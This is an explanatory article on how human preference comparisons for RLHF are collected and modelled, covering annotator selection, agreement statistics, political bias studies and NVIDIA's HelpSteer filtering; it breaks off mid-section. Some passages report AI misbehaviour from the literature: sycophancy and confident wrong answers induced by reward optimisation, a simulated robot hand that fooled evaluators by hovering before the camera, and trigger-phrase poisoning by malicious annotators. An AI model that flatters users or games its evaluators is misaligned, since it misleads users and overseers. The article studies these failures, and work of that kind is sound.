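# Collecting Human Preference Comparisons for RLHF: Bias, Representativeness and Cost

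## How human comparisons train a model, and where Casper et al. saw trouble

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. For a language model, the judgement is usually a comparison, in which one person reads a prompt and two or more answers to it, then says which answer is better. The people who make these comparisons are called annotators (many sources say labelers, raters or crowdworkers), and the answers they compare are called candidate responses. The prompts, responses and choices together make up a preference dataset.

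Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its present shape in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. Their contractors needed three to five seconds per choice, and each experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Developers of language models then adopted the method, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still describe it as a central framework for fitting such models to human preferences.

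RLHF is most useful where no answer key exists. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but nobody can look up which of two poems is better or which of two explanations is clearer. Developers must rely on people's opinions for such questions, so the results depend a good deal on how well those people judge, who they are and how many of them the developer can afford.

### The three steps

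Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the language model against it. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, is a convenient case to walk through, because Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, published the details. (They count differently. Their first step is to train the model on answers that people wrote themselves, for about 13,000 prompts, and their second covers both the comparisons and the reward model.)

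OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine candidate responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. These comparisons provide less information than the same number of separate judgements because they all come from one person reading one prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they had to keep all the pairs from a prompt together.

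Next the developer trains the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that predicts human approval. OpenAI's was a six-billion-parameter language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a score. OpenAI trained it on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, all without human involvement. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting version, because otherwise it would learn to produce text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. The developer can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on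 the same comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Why annotators compare

Writing a model answer takes skill and time, but many people who could not write a good sonnet or a clear explanation of inflation can tell which of two is better. Lambert gives this as the reason for collecting preferences in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF. Liu and colleagues add that for qualities such as tone or politeness, there is rarely one correct response that an annotator could write.

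Comparisons can be more accurate than scores, even though scores can be sorted into order and so seem to contain more information. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested both methods on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people, randomly assigning each person to enter numbers or pick from pairs, then converted the numbers into choices and counted the errors. People who estimated distances between cities got the order wrong 46% of the time, compared with 17% for people who picked the longer distance. For the areas of circles, the error rates were 18% and 6%. People do not seem to compare things by scoring each one first and subtracting.

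The two tasks closest to judging a chatbot had no true answer, so Shah and colleagues measured how often people disagreed. Comparing had a much smaller advantage on these tasks. Disagreement was 29% with comparisons and 31% with ratings for advertising taglines, and 22% and 27% for the relevance of search results. Comparing was still faster (251 seconds against 342 for the taglines), although some of the saving may come from having fewer answers to give when items are paired. A comparison also provides only one bit of information, so Shah and colleagues recommend comparisons only where their errors are low enough to make up for that. They suggest checking this with a small trial on questions with known answers.

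### From choices to scores

Something has to turn a pile of choices into numbers. The standard tool is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and P is the chance that an annotator picks A. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 2.20 gives 90%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds of picking A, so 90% corresponds to ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Chess ratings use the same idea, where a difference in points corresponds to a chance of winning. Adding 100 to every score doesn't change the predicted choices, so a reward of 7 has meaning only relative to other rewards.

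Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each comparison, the training loss is −ln P(chosen over rejected), which is small when the model scores the chosen answer higher and large when it scores the rejected answer much higher.

Annotators slip, of course. Suppose that people truly prefer A to B 90% of the time, and that 20% of the labels then flip at random. The share of labels for A becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The same flips do different amounts of damage to weak and strong preferences:

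| True share for A | Share after 20% flips | True gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

The order stays the same, but no preference, however strong, can now show above 80%, so a near-unanimous verdict looks much like a clear majority. Telling the 90% preference from a coin toss also takes roughly three times as many comparisons as before. Because the last step of training weighs the reward against a fixed penalty for drifting, smaller gaps in reward push the model less strongly towards the better answer.

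Developers can allow for some of this. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, because people still make errors even when the right choice is obvious. (A random answer is right half the time, so this amounts to flipping 5% of labels.) The correction works only for random errors. If annotators share a bias, such as towards longer answers, more data makes the reward model predict the wrong preference with greater confidence.

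### Agreement, and what it cannot tell

Since nobody knows the true preference, researchers usually check annotators against each other. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two people make the same choice. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% among the annotators who produced their training data, and 77.3% in a second group hired without the screening test. Casper and colleagues found rates from 63% to 77% across three early projects, including agreement between annotators and researchers.

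These figures flatter the judges a little, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa removes the part that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For a two-way choice in which each option wins half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. So 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26. The correction for chance is larger when the choices are lopsided. If both judges pick the first answer 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of items by chance, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16. This unweighted kappa counts all disagreements equally, which suits a choice between two answers, but on a graded scale it counts a slight difference as heavily as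 opposite ratings.

You can't tell from either number why people disagree. Agreement of 73% could arise because all annotators want the same thing and each picks the wrong answer 16% of the time, or because nobody makes mistakes and the population splits 84 to 16 on every question. More careful annotators would help in the first case but not in the second, where treating the 16% as error would discard the preferences of a real minority. The Bradley-Terry fit cannot distinguish the two cases.

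### The problems Casper and colleagues listed

The survey by Casper et al. covers all of RLHF. Ten of the problems it lists concern human feedback, and an eleventh, filed under reward models, concerns combining many people's feedback into one score. They label each problem tractable or fundamental and give a short reason in an appendix.

| Problem | Label | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative annotators, poor-quality work | Tractable | Better selection and training |
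| Annotators with harmful biases or opinions | Tractable | Better selection and training |
| Malicious annotators who poison the data | Tractable | Selection and quality checks |
| Careless mistakes | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks |
| Annotators who see only part of the picture | Tractable | Show them all that the model observes |
| Skewed choice of examples | Tractable | Better curation |
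| Tasks too hard to judge | Fundamental | Human intelligence has limits |
| Annotators who can be misled | Fundamental | Human fallibility never goes away |
| Cost against quality | Fundamental | Good, diverse examples take more effort |
| Richness against efficiency | Fundamental | Richer judgements take more effort |
| One reward function for a diverse society | Fundamental | A limit on alignment in general |

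The strength of the evidence varies widely between entries. To support their concern about annotator selection, Casper and colleagues cite studies in which ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, and annotator pools at OpenAI and Anthropic that did not mirror the general population. They concede that the exact cause of the political shift is unclear. Their argument about poisoning rests mostly on analogy. An annotator free to hold any conversation could reward bad behaviour whenever a certain trigger phrase appears, which would teach the model to behave badly in response to that phrase. Similar attacks work on other kinds of training data, but how feasible this one is remained an open question.

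Carelessness has more ordinary causes. Many annotators earn a fixed sum per item, which rewards haste, and some pass the work to a chatbot. Partial information can also mislead annotators. In one case, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, because annotators watching on a flat screen could not tell this from a real grasp. The choice of examples can also be a problem, since the conversations annotators have with a model may not resemble those its eventual users will have.

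The first two fundamental problems are related. Experiments on summaries have found that people miss serious errors in difficult work even with unlimited time. Because the reward model learns what people approve of, training pushes the language model towards whatever wins approval, including sounding confident when wrong and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Unlike an ordinary annotator mistake, this problem gets worse the harder the developer optimises, because training in effect searches for answers that win approval despite being wrong.

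There is also a trade-off between cost and quality. Long conversations take longer to judge, so a fixed budget buys fewer of them, and Casper and colleagues expect models to behave less well in long conversations as a result. They also expect companies with tight budgets to turn to free data from their own users, which brings biases and a risk of poisoning.

### Is the division sharp?

Casper et al. call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a different method. When a problem is fundamental, developers should avoid RLHF or add other safeguards. Casper et al. describe the distinction as soft and several of their classifications as marginal.

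The distinction between tractable and fundamental problems looks less sharp than that. Casper et al. class careless mistakes as tractable because better conditions reduce them, though they admit in the appendix that such mistakes will never disappear. They class the trade-off between cost and quality as fundamental, but it seems similar, since it will never disappear either and a bigger budget eases it. Moreover, any method that learns from human labels has to pay for good ones, so replacing RLHF with another such method would not lower the cost. The entry on a diverse society has the same difficulty. Casper et al. more or less acknowledge this in the appendix, where they call the classification trivial because the limit applies to AI alignment as a whole.

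The strongest case for a real boundary between tractable and fundamental problems is the task that is too hard for people to judge. Better selection, training or pay won't enable annotators to evaluate work that is beyond human understanding. But whether RLHF can address this problem depends largely on what counts as RLHF. Casper and colleagues define it broadly, as any method that combines feedback collection, reward modelling and optimisation, and they list AI assistance for annotators among the ways to improve the feedback. If a person helped by an AI critic can judge what a person alone cannot, then RLHF under this definition can address part of the problem.

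The list is still a good rough guide to where money and management help, but the problems in it are connected. A developer who solves the tractable problem of selection by hiring a perfectly representative sample will still face the last problem in the table when they train a single reward model on everyone's choices.

### What a comparison leaves out

The trade-off between richness and efficiency deserves a closer look, because it concerns the comparison itself. Casper and colleagues give a small example. An evaluator always recognises actions of type A as worth 1. Actions of type B look worth 10 in 40% of cases, and in the other 60% the evaluator overlooks their value and puts them at 0. Put one of each side by side and A wins 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of A, and training steers the model towards A. Yet the average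 value the evaluator sees in B is 0.4 × 10 = 4, four times that of A. (If B is really worth 10 even when the evaluator fails to notice, the loss is larger still.)

If the 10 were 10,000, A would still win 60% of the comparisons, because a choice records which answer won but not by how much. Casper and colleagues say that comparisons favour a high median over a high average. In this case, the median value is 1 for A and 0 for B. Scores would have given the right result here, but annotators use scales differently, and the order in which examples appear affects the scores they give.

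Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove this point in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Their argument involves two language models, each better than the other on one of two prompts. Two people agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. One cares more about a dangerous error in medical advice, the other about a matter of style. Their comparisons are identical, so any training procedure that uses only comparisons must pick the same model for both people, and that model is the wrong choice for one of them.

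The proof assumes that people choose without noise, but real choices are noisy, and people pick the better answer more often when the difference is bigger. How often they pick it can therefore indicate how strongly they prefer it. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains how ordinary reward models can learn preference strength this way, helped by neural networks' ability to apply what they learn from one pair to similar pairs. But the frequencies are misleading in the example of A and B, and Whitfill and Slocum give a case where they fail to separate a minor preference from an important one. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without a glaring spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choices come out near 100%, so the formula gives them the same importance. Frequencies are also hard to observe, since most datasets contain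 each pair of answers only once.

To measure how strongly annotators preferred one answer to another, Whitfill and Slocum asked five of them how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, for more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing an answer. In a test of 401 cases, each a choice between two models that differed on three prompts, training on choices alone favoured the model the annotator preferred 83% of the time, compared with 90% for training on stated payments. In ordinary full-scale training the benefit was modest. The two methods produced the preferred answer about equally often (51.1% and 51.6%), and differed clearly only when Whitfill and Slocum weighted the cases by what was at stake (52.8% and 56.7%). The payments were hypothetical, and the group of annotators was small.

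Still, an extra 6–10% is small for a trade-off labelled fundamental, and it may even be possible to avoid it. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates the strength of a preference from how long the annotator takes, since strong preferences produce quick choices. When answers are several paragraphs long, though, reading time may obscure this signal. Lambert notes that annotators often already grade the strength of their preference, on an eight-point scale for Anthropic's early Claude models, but that almost everyone discards this information by reducing the grades to chosen and rejected before training.

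### One score for many people

The same arithmetic applies if the two kinds of case in that example are two kinds of person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. A minority need the grant badly. The comparisons favour leaving it out, so the trained chatbot mentions it less, even though mentioning it would bring more benefit on average.

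They also showed that when annotators' opinions differ and the pairs for comparison are drawn at random, the scores from a Bradley-Terry fit rank answers by Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers in the pool. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average benefit even when a majority prefers the more beneficial answer in every pair. Ranking by Borda count also means that an answer's rank depends on which other answers the developer included, and that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences, as voters sometimes can.

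The two rankings agree under one fairly natural condition, that opinions scatter around the average in the same way for every answer. Pooling is therefore harmless when people differ a little about everything, but it goes wrong when people are indifferent to most answers and some of them care enormously about a few. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without a record of who made each comparison, no fitting method can always recover the average, even from unlimited comparisons. Knowing who chose what helps only if the same person chooses repeatedly, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that repeated comparisons from one user are hard to get even on platforms that collect many overall.

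Some of the damage can be repaired within RLHF. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, without labeling which pairs were which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. Their alternative gives each answer a spread of possible scores, which is wide where the data conflict. When they ranked answers by the low end of the spread, the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

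A spread of scores shows that people disagree, but not whose view should win. By default, an ordinary reward model favours the views of whoever supplied most of the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise notes, in statistical terms, that pooled comparisons do not yield a neutral human preference, only a score that reflects how the developer sampled people and fitted their choices. The same procedure can produce a different score with different annotators.

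## OpenAI's and Anthropic's first annotators

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of the people who made its preference comparisons. OpenAI looked for annotators who judged answers much as its own researchers did, while Anthropic looked for people who held interesting conversations and mostly let them decide what made an answer good.

### OpenAI's screening test

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Customers' prompts sometimes touched on upsetting or controversial subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted annotators who would notice such material. They tested candidates in four ways:

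1. Candidates flagged prompts and answers that they found sensitive, meaning anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, including political content. The researchers flagged the same texts and measured agreement.
2. Candidates ranked several answers to customers' prompts, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7.
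4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this question to assemble a team with a broad range.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on flags and on rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Ouyang and colleagues describe the final choice as subjective.

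OpenAI's annotators read each prompt, scored each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice or a moral judgement. They then ranked the answers from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality but dropped them before training the reward model. Annotators could skip unclear prompts and ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

OpenAI evaluated InstructGPT by a different standard from the one it used in training. It told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness during training data collection, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

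### Anthropic's spot-checks

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's project, which began with American workers on Mechanical Turk who held the site's "master" qualification. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and drew the model into interesting discussions would also be better judges of its answers, and writing was easier to check than judgement. About 20 workers had produced some 80% of the data, so the researchers read those workers' conversations and kept a list of the workers whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. Together with similarly lightly vetted recruits from Upwork, they formed a "select" group of around 30. A larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers mainly did red-teaming, trying to provoke the model into harmful answers.

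Anthropic's annotators wrote their own prompts, whereas most of OpenAI's prompts came from customers. At each turn of a conversation, the annotator saw two responses, marked which was better and how strongly, and then continued the conversation. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons, and the full dataset contained roughly 160,000. Red-teamers picked the more harmful response, so their conversations tended to become more harmful. Bai and colleagues removed the comparisons with the weakest preferences, then discarded the strength ratings.

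Anthropic says it largely let workers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. But its longer instructions gave them more direction by evaluating sample answers. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. Anthropic criticized an answer that supported bad advice with invented statistics, and another in which the AI claimed to have consulted its son Cody. It praised a cautious answer that recommended introducing the animals gradually and seeing a vet if problems persisted. Although Anthropic warned workers against rewarding falsehoods, they often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

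Developers commonly check annotators by mixing in examples that researchers have already labelled and counting how often the labels match. This was hard to do with open-ended conversations, so Bai and colleagues had workers review each other's choices instead. Workers who often raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because choosing between two responses on those topics was harder. Filtering on agreement would have penalised some of the conversations the researchers most wanted.

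When the researchers later made their own choices on about 320 examples, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, but they suspect the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model also did several percentage points worse on it than on the full test set.

This 63% is the rate of agreement between researchers and annotators, while OpenAI's 72.6% is the rate of agreement among annotators, and the tasks also differed. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that screening works.

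### Who the annotators were

Both developers surveyed their annotators. The figures below come from the papers' own tables, with some categories combined.

| | OpenAI (19 replies) | Anthropic, select (28) | Anthropic, general (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 50% | 54% | 47% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 65 or older | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |

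Casper and colleagues write that roughly half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi. OpenAI's table gives 22% for each nationality. The percentages are consistent with 18 people answering the question: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Eight out of 18 is 44%, so "roughly half" is a little high. A bigger problem is that more than half the team did not answer. In a team of 40, the true share could be from 20%, if none of the 22 who did not answer came from those two countries, to 75%, if all of them did.

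Casper and colleagues report that Anthropic's workforce was 68% white and was hired from an initial population that was 82% white. Both percentages match the table (19 of 28 people and 94 of 115), but the description is misleading. The 115 general workers were a second group doing other tasks, and about half of the 28 select workers came from Upwork and had never belonged to the Mechanical Turk pool. The difference between 82% and 68% therefore does not measure the effect of Anthropic's selection.

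Neither survey asked about politics, religion or income. This makes it difficult to connect the annotators' opinions with those of the models.

### Does screening import the researchers' views?

Casper and colleagues see a clear selection effect in OpenAI's practice of choosing annotators who agree with its researchers. In a hypothetical example, suppose a quarter of the test questions are about values, and every candidate matches the researchers on 80% of the other questions. Candidates who share the researchers' values also match them on 80% of the values questions, while candidates with opposite values match them on only 20%. The first group scores 80% overall and the second scores 65% (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20%). A 75% cutoff would reject the second group, although its members are just as careful.

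The remaining team will also look more reliable, although no one has become more accurate. If slips are independent, two like-minded annotators agree on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²), which is 4.5 points higher than the 63.5% average agreement in a large team split evenly between the two groups.

How much of this happened at OpenAI depends on how many test questions involved values. Among the prompts for training the reward model, 7.7% asked for opinionated content and 1.1% for a moral judgement. If 7.7% of the ranking test had been about values, the candidates with opposite values would have scored 75.4% and narrowly passed. The flagging test seems the more likely cause, because whether a political remark is sensitive is partly a question of values. OpenAI has not published the rejected candidates' scores, which would help to settle this.

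OpenAI's unscreened second group of annotators came from the same suppliers as the screened group but agreed with each other more often (77.3% against 72.6%, with margins of error of about 1.5 points), so this comparison gives no sign that screening raised agreement. The unscreened group also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened one. In another experiment, Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators whose comparisons they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the remaining group with 69.6%.

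These results suggest that the screened annotators' tastes were not very unusual compared with those of other contractors. The results are weaker evidence about contested questions, because someone can disagree with OpenAI's researchers about politics and still prefer a model that follows instructions.

Researchers can influence the data by instructing annotators as well as by selecting them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were also training InstructGPT on their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and settled the borderline cases. The model's habit of hedging may be an example. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed factors such as the density of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this habit came partly from their instruction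 to reward humility about what one knows, which a perfectly representative group of annotators would also have received.

### Where does the political lean come from?

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence that tuning changes a model's apparent opinions. They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research polls. For each question, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and the score drops as the model's answers get further from the group's on the response scale. If a group answers "a great deal", for example, a model scores lower for "not at all" than for "a fair amount".

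The table shows the scores for an untuned OpenAI model and one that OpenAI had trained with RLHF.

| Group | davinci (untuned) | text-davinci-003 (RLHF) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The tuned model matched every group less well, including liberals, but the drop was smallest for them. People often summarise this result inaccurately by saying that RLHF moved the model towards liberals. Much of the drop probably comes from overconfidence. The tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas the members of any real group disagree. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is higher than any large group of Democrats would give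 him.

Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI's tuned models best matched the views of groups that were liberal, well-off, educated and mostly not religious, and that this fits the annotators in the InstructGPT paper. The evidence for this match is limited, because OpenAI's survey of its annotators covered only one of those traits, education. The poll groups were also all American, while only three of the 18 annotators who gave a nationality were. Santurkar and colleagues warn in a footnote that their method cannot be said to recover the annotators' opinions, because the annotators and data behind OpenAI's commercial models are not public.

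Two of their other findings are also evidence against the idea that models simply copy their annotators. First, AI21's tuned model behaved much like the untuned ones, so tuning on human feedback does not always produce the shift. Second, all nine models matched people over 65 poorly. None of the annotators who answered OpenAI's survey were over 65, but that cannot explain why the untuned models also matched this group poorly.

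More recently, researchers have looked for the source of the lean by studying pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from the internet and elsewhere, separately from post-training, which is all later training, including RLHF. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled documents from the training data of three open models and used other language models to classify them. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by 1.7 to 2.6 times in pretraining data. Post-training data was available for only one of the models, OLMo 3. It contained less political material, but that material leaned further left, by 6.3 to 1 in the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data.

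Ceron and colleagues then tested the models on 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites. OLMo 3 already leaned the same way after pretraining as it did at the end, although its answers were less consistent. This makes it hard to attribute the direction of the lean to annotators, but post-training may have strengthened it. The model's positions correlated strongly with those in the training data at every stage (between 0.91 and 0.96). However, each correlation rests on only eight policy areas. All the datasets also lean in the same direction, so a model could match the data from one stage because of what it learned at another. Ceron and colleagues do not claim to have shown a cause.

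Pretraining can affect the reward model as well. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in values between reward models to their base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The biases persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models and controlled the source and amount of preference data. Because of that control, these differences cannot come from the annotators, though changing the annotators might also make a difference.

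Evidence on the other side comes from Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, who tested seven pairs of models before and after post-training. They described disputes between two countries and asked which had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China. Afterwards its average score corresponded to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven models shifted towards the side of their developer's country or region, a split that would come up by chance one time in eight. (A second test, which also weighs the size of the shifts, gives a probability of about 3%.)

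The title claims more than the experiment can support. Bladon and Bent concede that the untuned models may have had preferences that their questions did not reveal. They also cannot tell which part of post-training caused the shift, or whether any developer intended it. A preference for one country over another is also different from a lean to the political left.

Nobody has shown that annotators caused the political lean of tuned models. The suspicion is reasonable, since there is evidence that post-training can change a model's apparent opinions. But post-training combines the annotators' choices with the developer's instructions, example answers, choice of prompts and safety rules, and these studies do not separate their effects. A convincing test would be to train copies of one model on the same prompts and candidate responses, with the same instructions, and vary only who made the comparisons.

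### What developers should disclose

Casper and colleagues list five things about human feedback that companies should reveal to the public or to auditors. The two papers from 2022 cover most of them.

| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and its data | Names GPT-3 and cites an earlier paper | Cites an earlier paper |
| Selection and training of annotators | Four criteria with cutoffs; 19 survey replies | Spot-checks without a fixed standard; 143 survey replies |
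| Choice of examples | Mostly customers' prompts, at most 200 per user | Annotators' own conversations, in three batches |
| Type of feedback | Scores, then rankings of four to nine answers | Choice between two responses, with strength |
| Quality checks and consistency | Agreement within two groups; most comparisons judged once | Agreement with researchers; reasons other checks failed |

Both companies disclose least about pretraining, which may strongly affect political lean if the studies above are right. In describing how they chose examples, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their customers had joined from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, so the prompts came disproportionately from people in the company's network. Anthropic disclosed more than the checklist requires by publishing its helpfulness comparisons, which lets outsiders examine the annotators' choices.

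Outsiders can't tell from a description of a research project who trained the products that followed. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies could share sensitive details privately with auditors. In 2026 Bladon and Bent found that developers still disclosed too little to separate the effects of RLHF from those of example answers or safety training. As a next step, they propose studying models such as OLMo, whose developers release a copy after each stage of training, so that researchers can measure the lean just before and after training on the preference data.

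## HelpSteer3-Preference: specialist annotators and strict filtering

OpenAI collected a single judgement for most of its comparisons. To get better data, NVIDIA, a chip maker that also trains and releases language models, paid several people to judge each pair of answers and discarded inconsistent judgements. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest dataset in the resulting series. The dataset has 40,476 samples, each a conversation with two candidate responses, and more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on it.

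### Who judged, and how

NVIDIA divided the samples into four subsets. Any annotator the vendor Scale AI accepted could judge the 18,638 general samples, but the 4,918 on science and mathematics required a relevant degree, and the 8,857 on code required experience as a software engineer. A second vendor, the translation company Translated, supplied fluent speakers for 8,063 samples in 13 languages other than English. The annotators came from 77 countries, but the mix of countries differed by subset. About 85% of the general annotators were in the United States, Britain or Canada, while more than a third of the code annotators were in India or Egypt.

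Three to five annotators judged each sample independently. They chose one of six ratings, from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid. They were allowed to use a search engine but not AI tools.

The instructions settled many matters of taste in advance. They told annotators to prioritize overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity, and to consider length or complexity only when everything else was equal. If two responses seemed equally good, annotators were to slightly prefer the shorter one. They skipped unsafe requests and requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset has little on the subjects where people's values clash most.

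NVIDIA made its annotation process stricter with each dataset. For *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses, but only one person rated each response. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each response in *HelpSteer2*, and added two more when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. They and Scale AI then discarded about half of the annotations, including those of people who consistently disagreed with others.

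The change seemed to help. Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same base model on several datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer counts as correct. The model trained on HelpSteer got 66.1% right, the one trained on Anthropic's early data got 73.9%, and the one trained on HelpSteer2, which has only about 10,000 pairs, got 88.8%. The annotators can't be credited with all of the improvement, because HelpSteer2's responses also came from stronger and more varied models.

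### From five judgements to one label

HelpSteer3-Preference uses a filter that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had developed for an earlier set of comparisons. It has five steps:

1. Drop the sample if anyone declared both responses invalid. (The earlier version dropped only that person's judgement.)
2. Keep the three judgements that are closest to each other.
3. Drop the sample if those three span more than two points.
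4. Average the three and round to the nearest whole number.
5. If the result is 0, publish the sample but don't train the reward model on it.

Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3. The three closest scores are −2, −2 and −1, which average −1.67 and round to −2, so the first response is labelled better. The label doesn't show that two of the five annotators preferred the second response, one of them strongly. Without the second step, the sample would have counted as a tie, because all five scores average −0.2, which rounds to 0.

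After these steps, the reward model trains only on samples where all three remaining annotators prefer the same response. If they prefer different responses, their scores can only be a mix of −1 and +1, because −1 and +2 are three points apart, too far to pass the filter. Any such mix averages a third of a point either way, which rounds to 0, so the sample is excluded. One dissenter is enough to remove a sample judged by only three people, but a sample judged by five can stay despite two dissenters if their judgements are the ones dropped.

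This makes preferences look stronger than they are. Suppose that people split in the same proportion on every pair of a certain kind, such as a detailed answer against a brief one, and that three people judge each pair:

| True split | Pairs on which all three agree | Majority's share of those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 28% | 77% |
| 80 to 20 | 52% | 98% |
| 95 to 5 | 86% | over 99.9% |

In the second row, the Bradley-Terry gap exactly triples, from ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 to ln(0.8³/0.2³) = 4.16. This helps if the 20% were annotator mistakes, because mistakes shrink the gap and the filter restores it. But if the 20% came from people with different tastes, the reward model is trained on data that leaves out most of their preferences.

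### What a kappa of 0.89 measures

Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference. Weighted kappa suits graded judgements because large disagreements count for more than small ones:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared distance between judgements of the same sample) / (average squared distance expected by chance)

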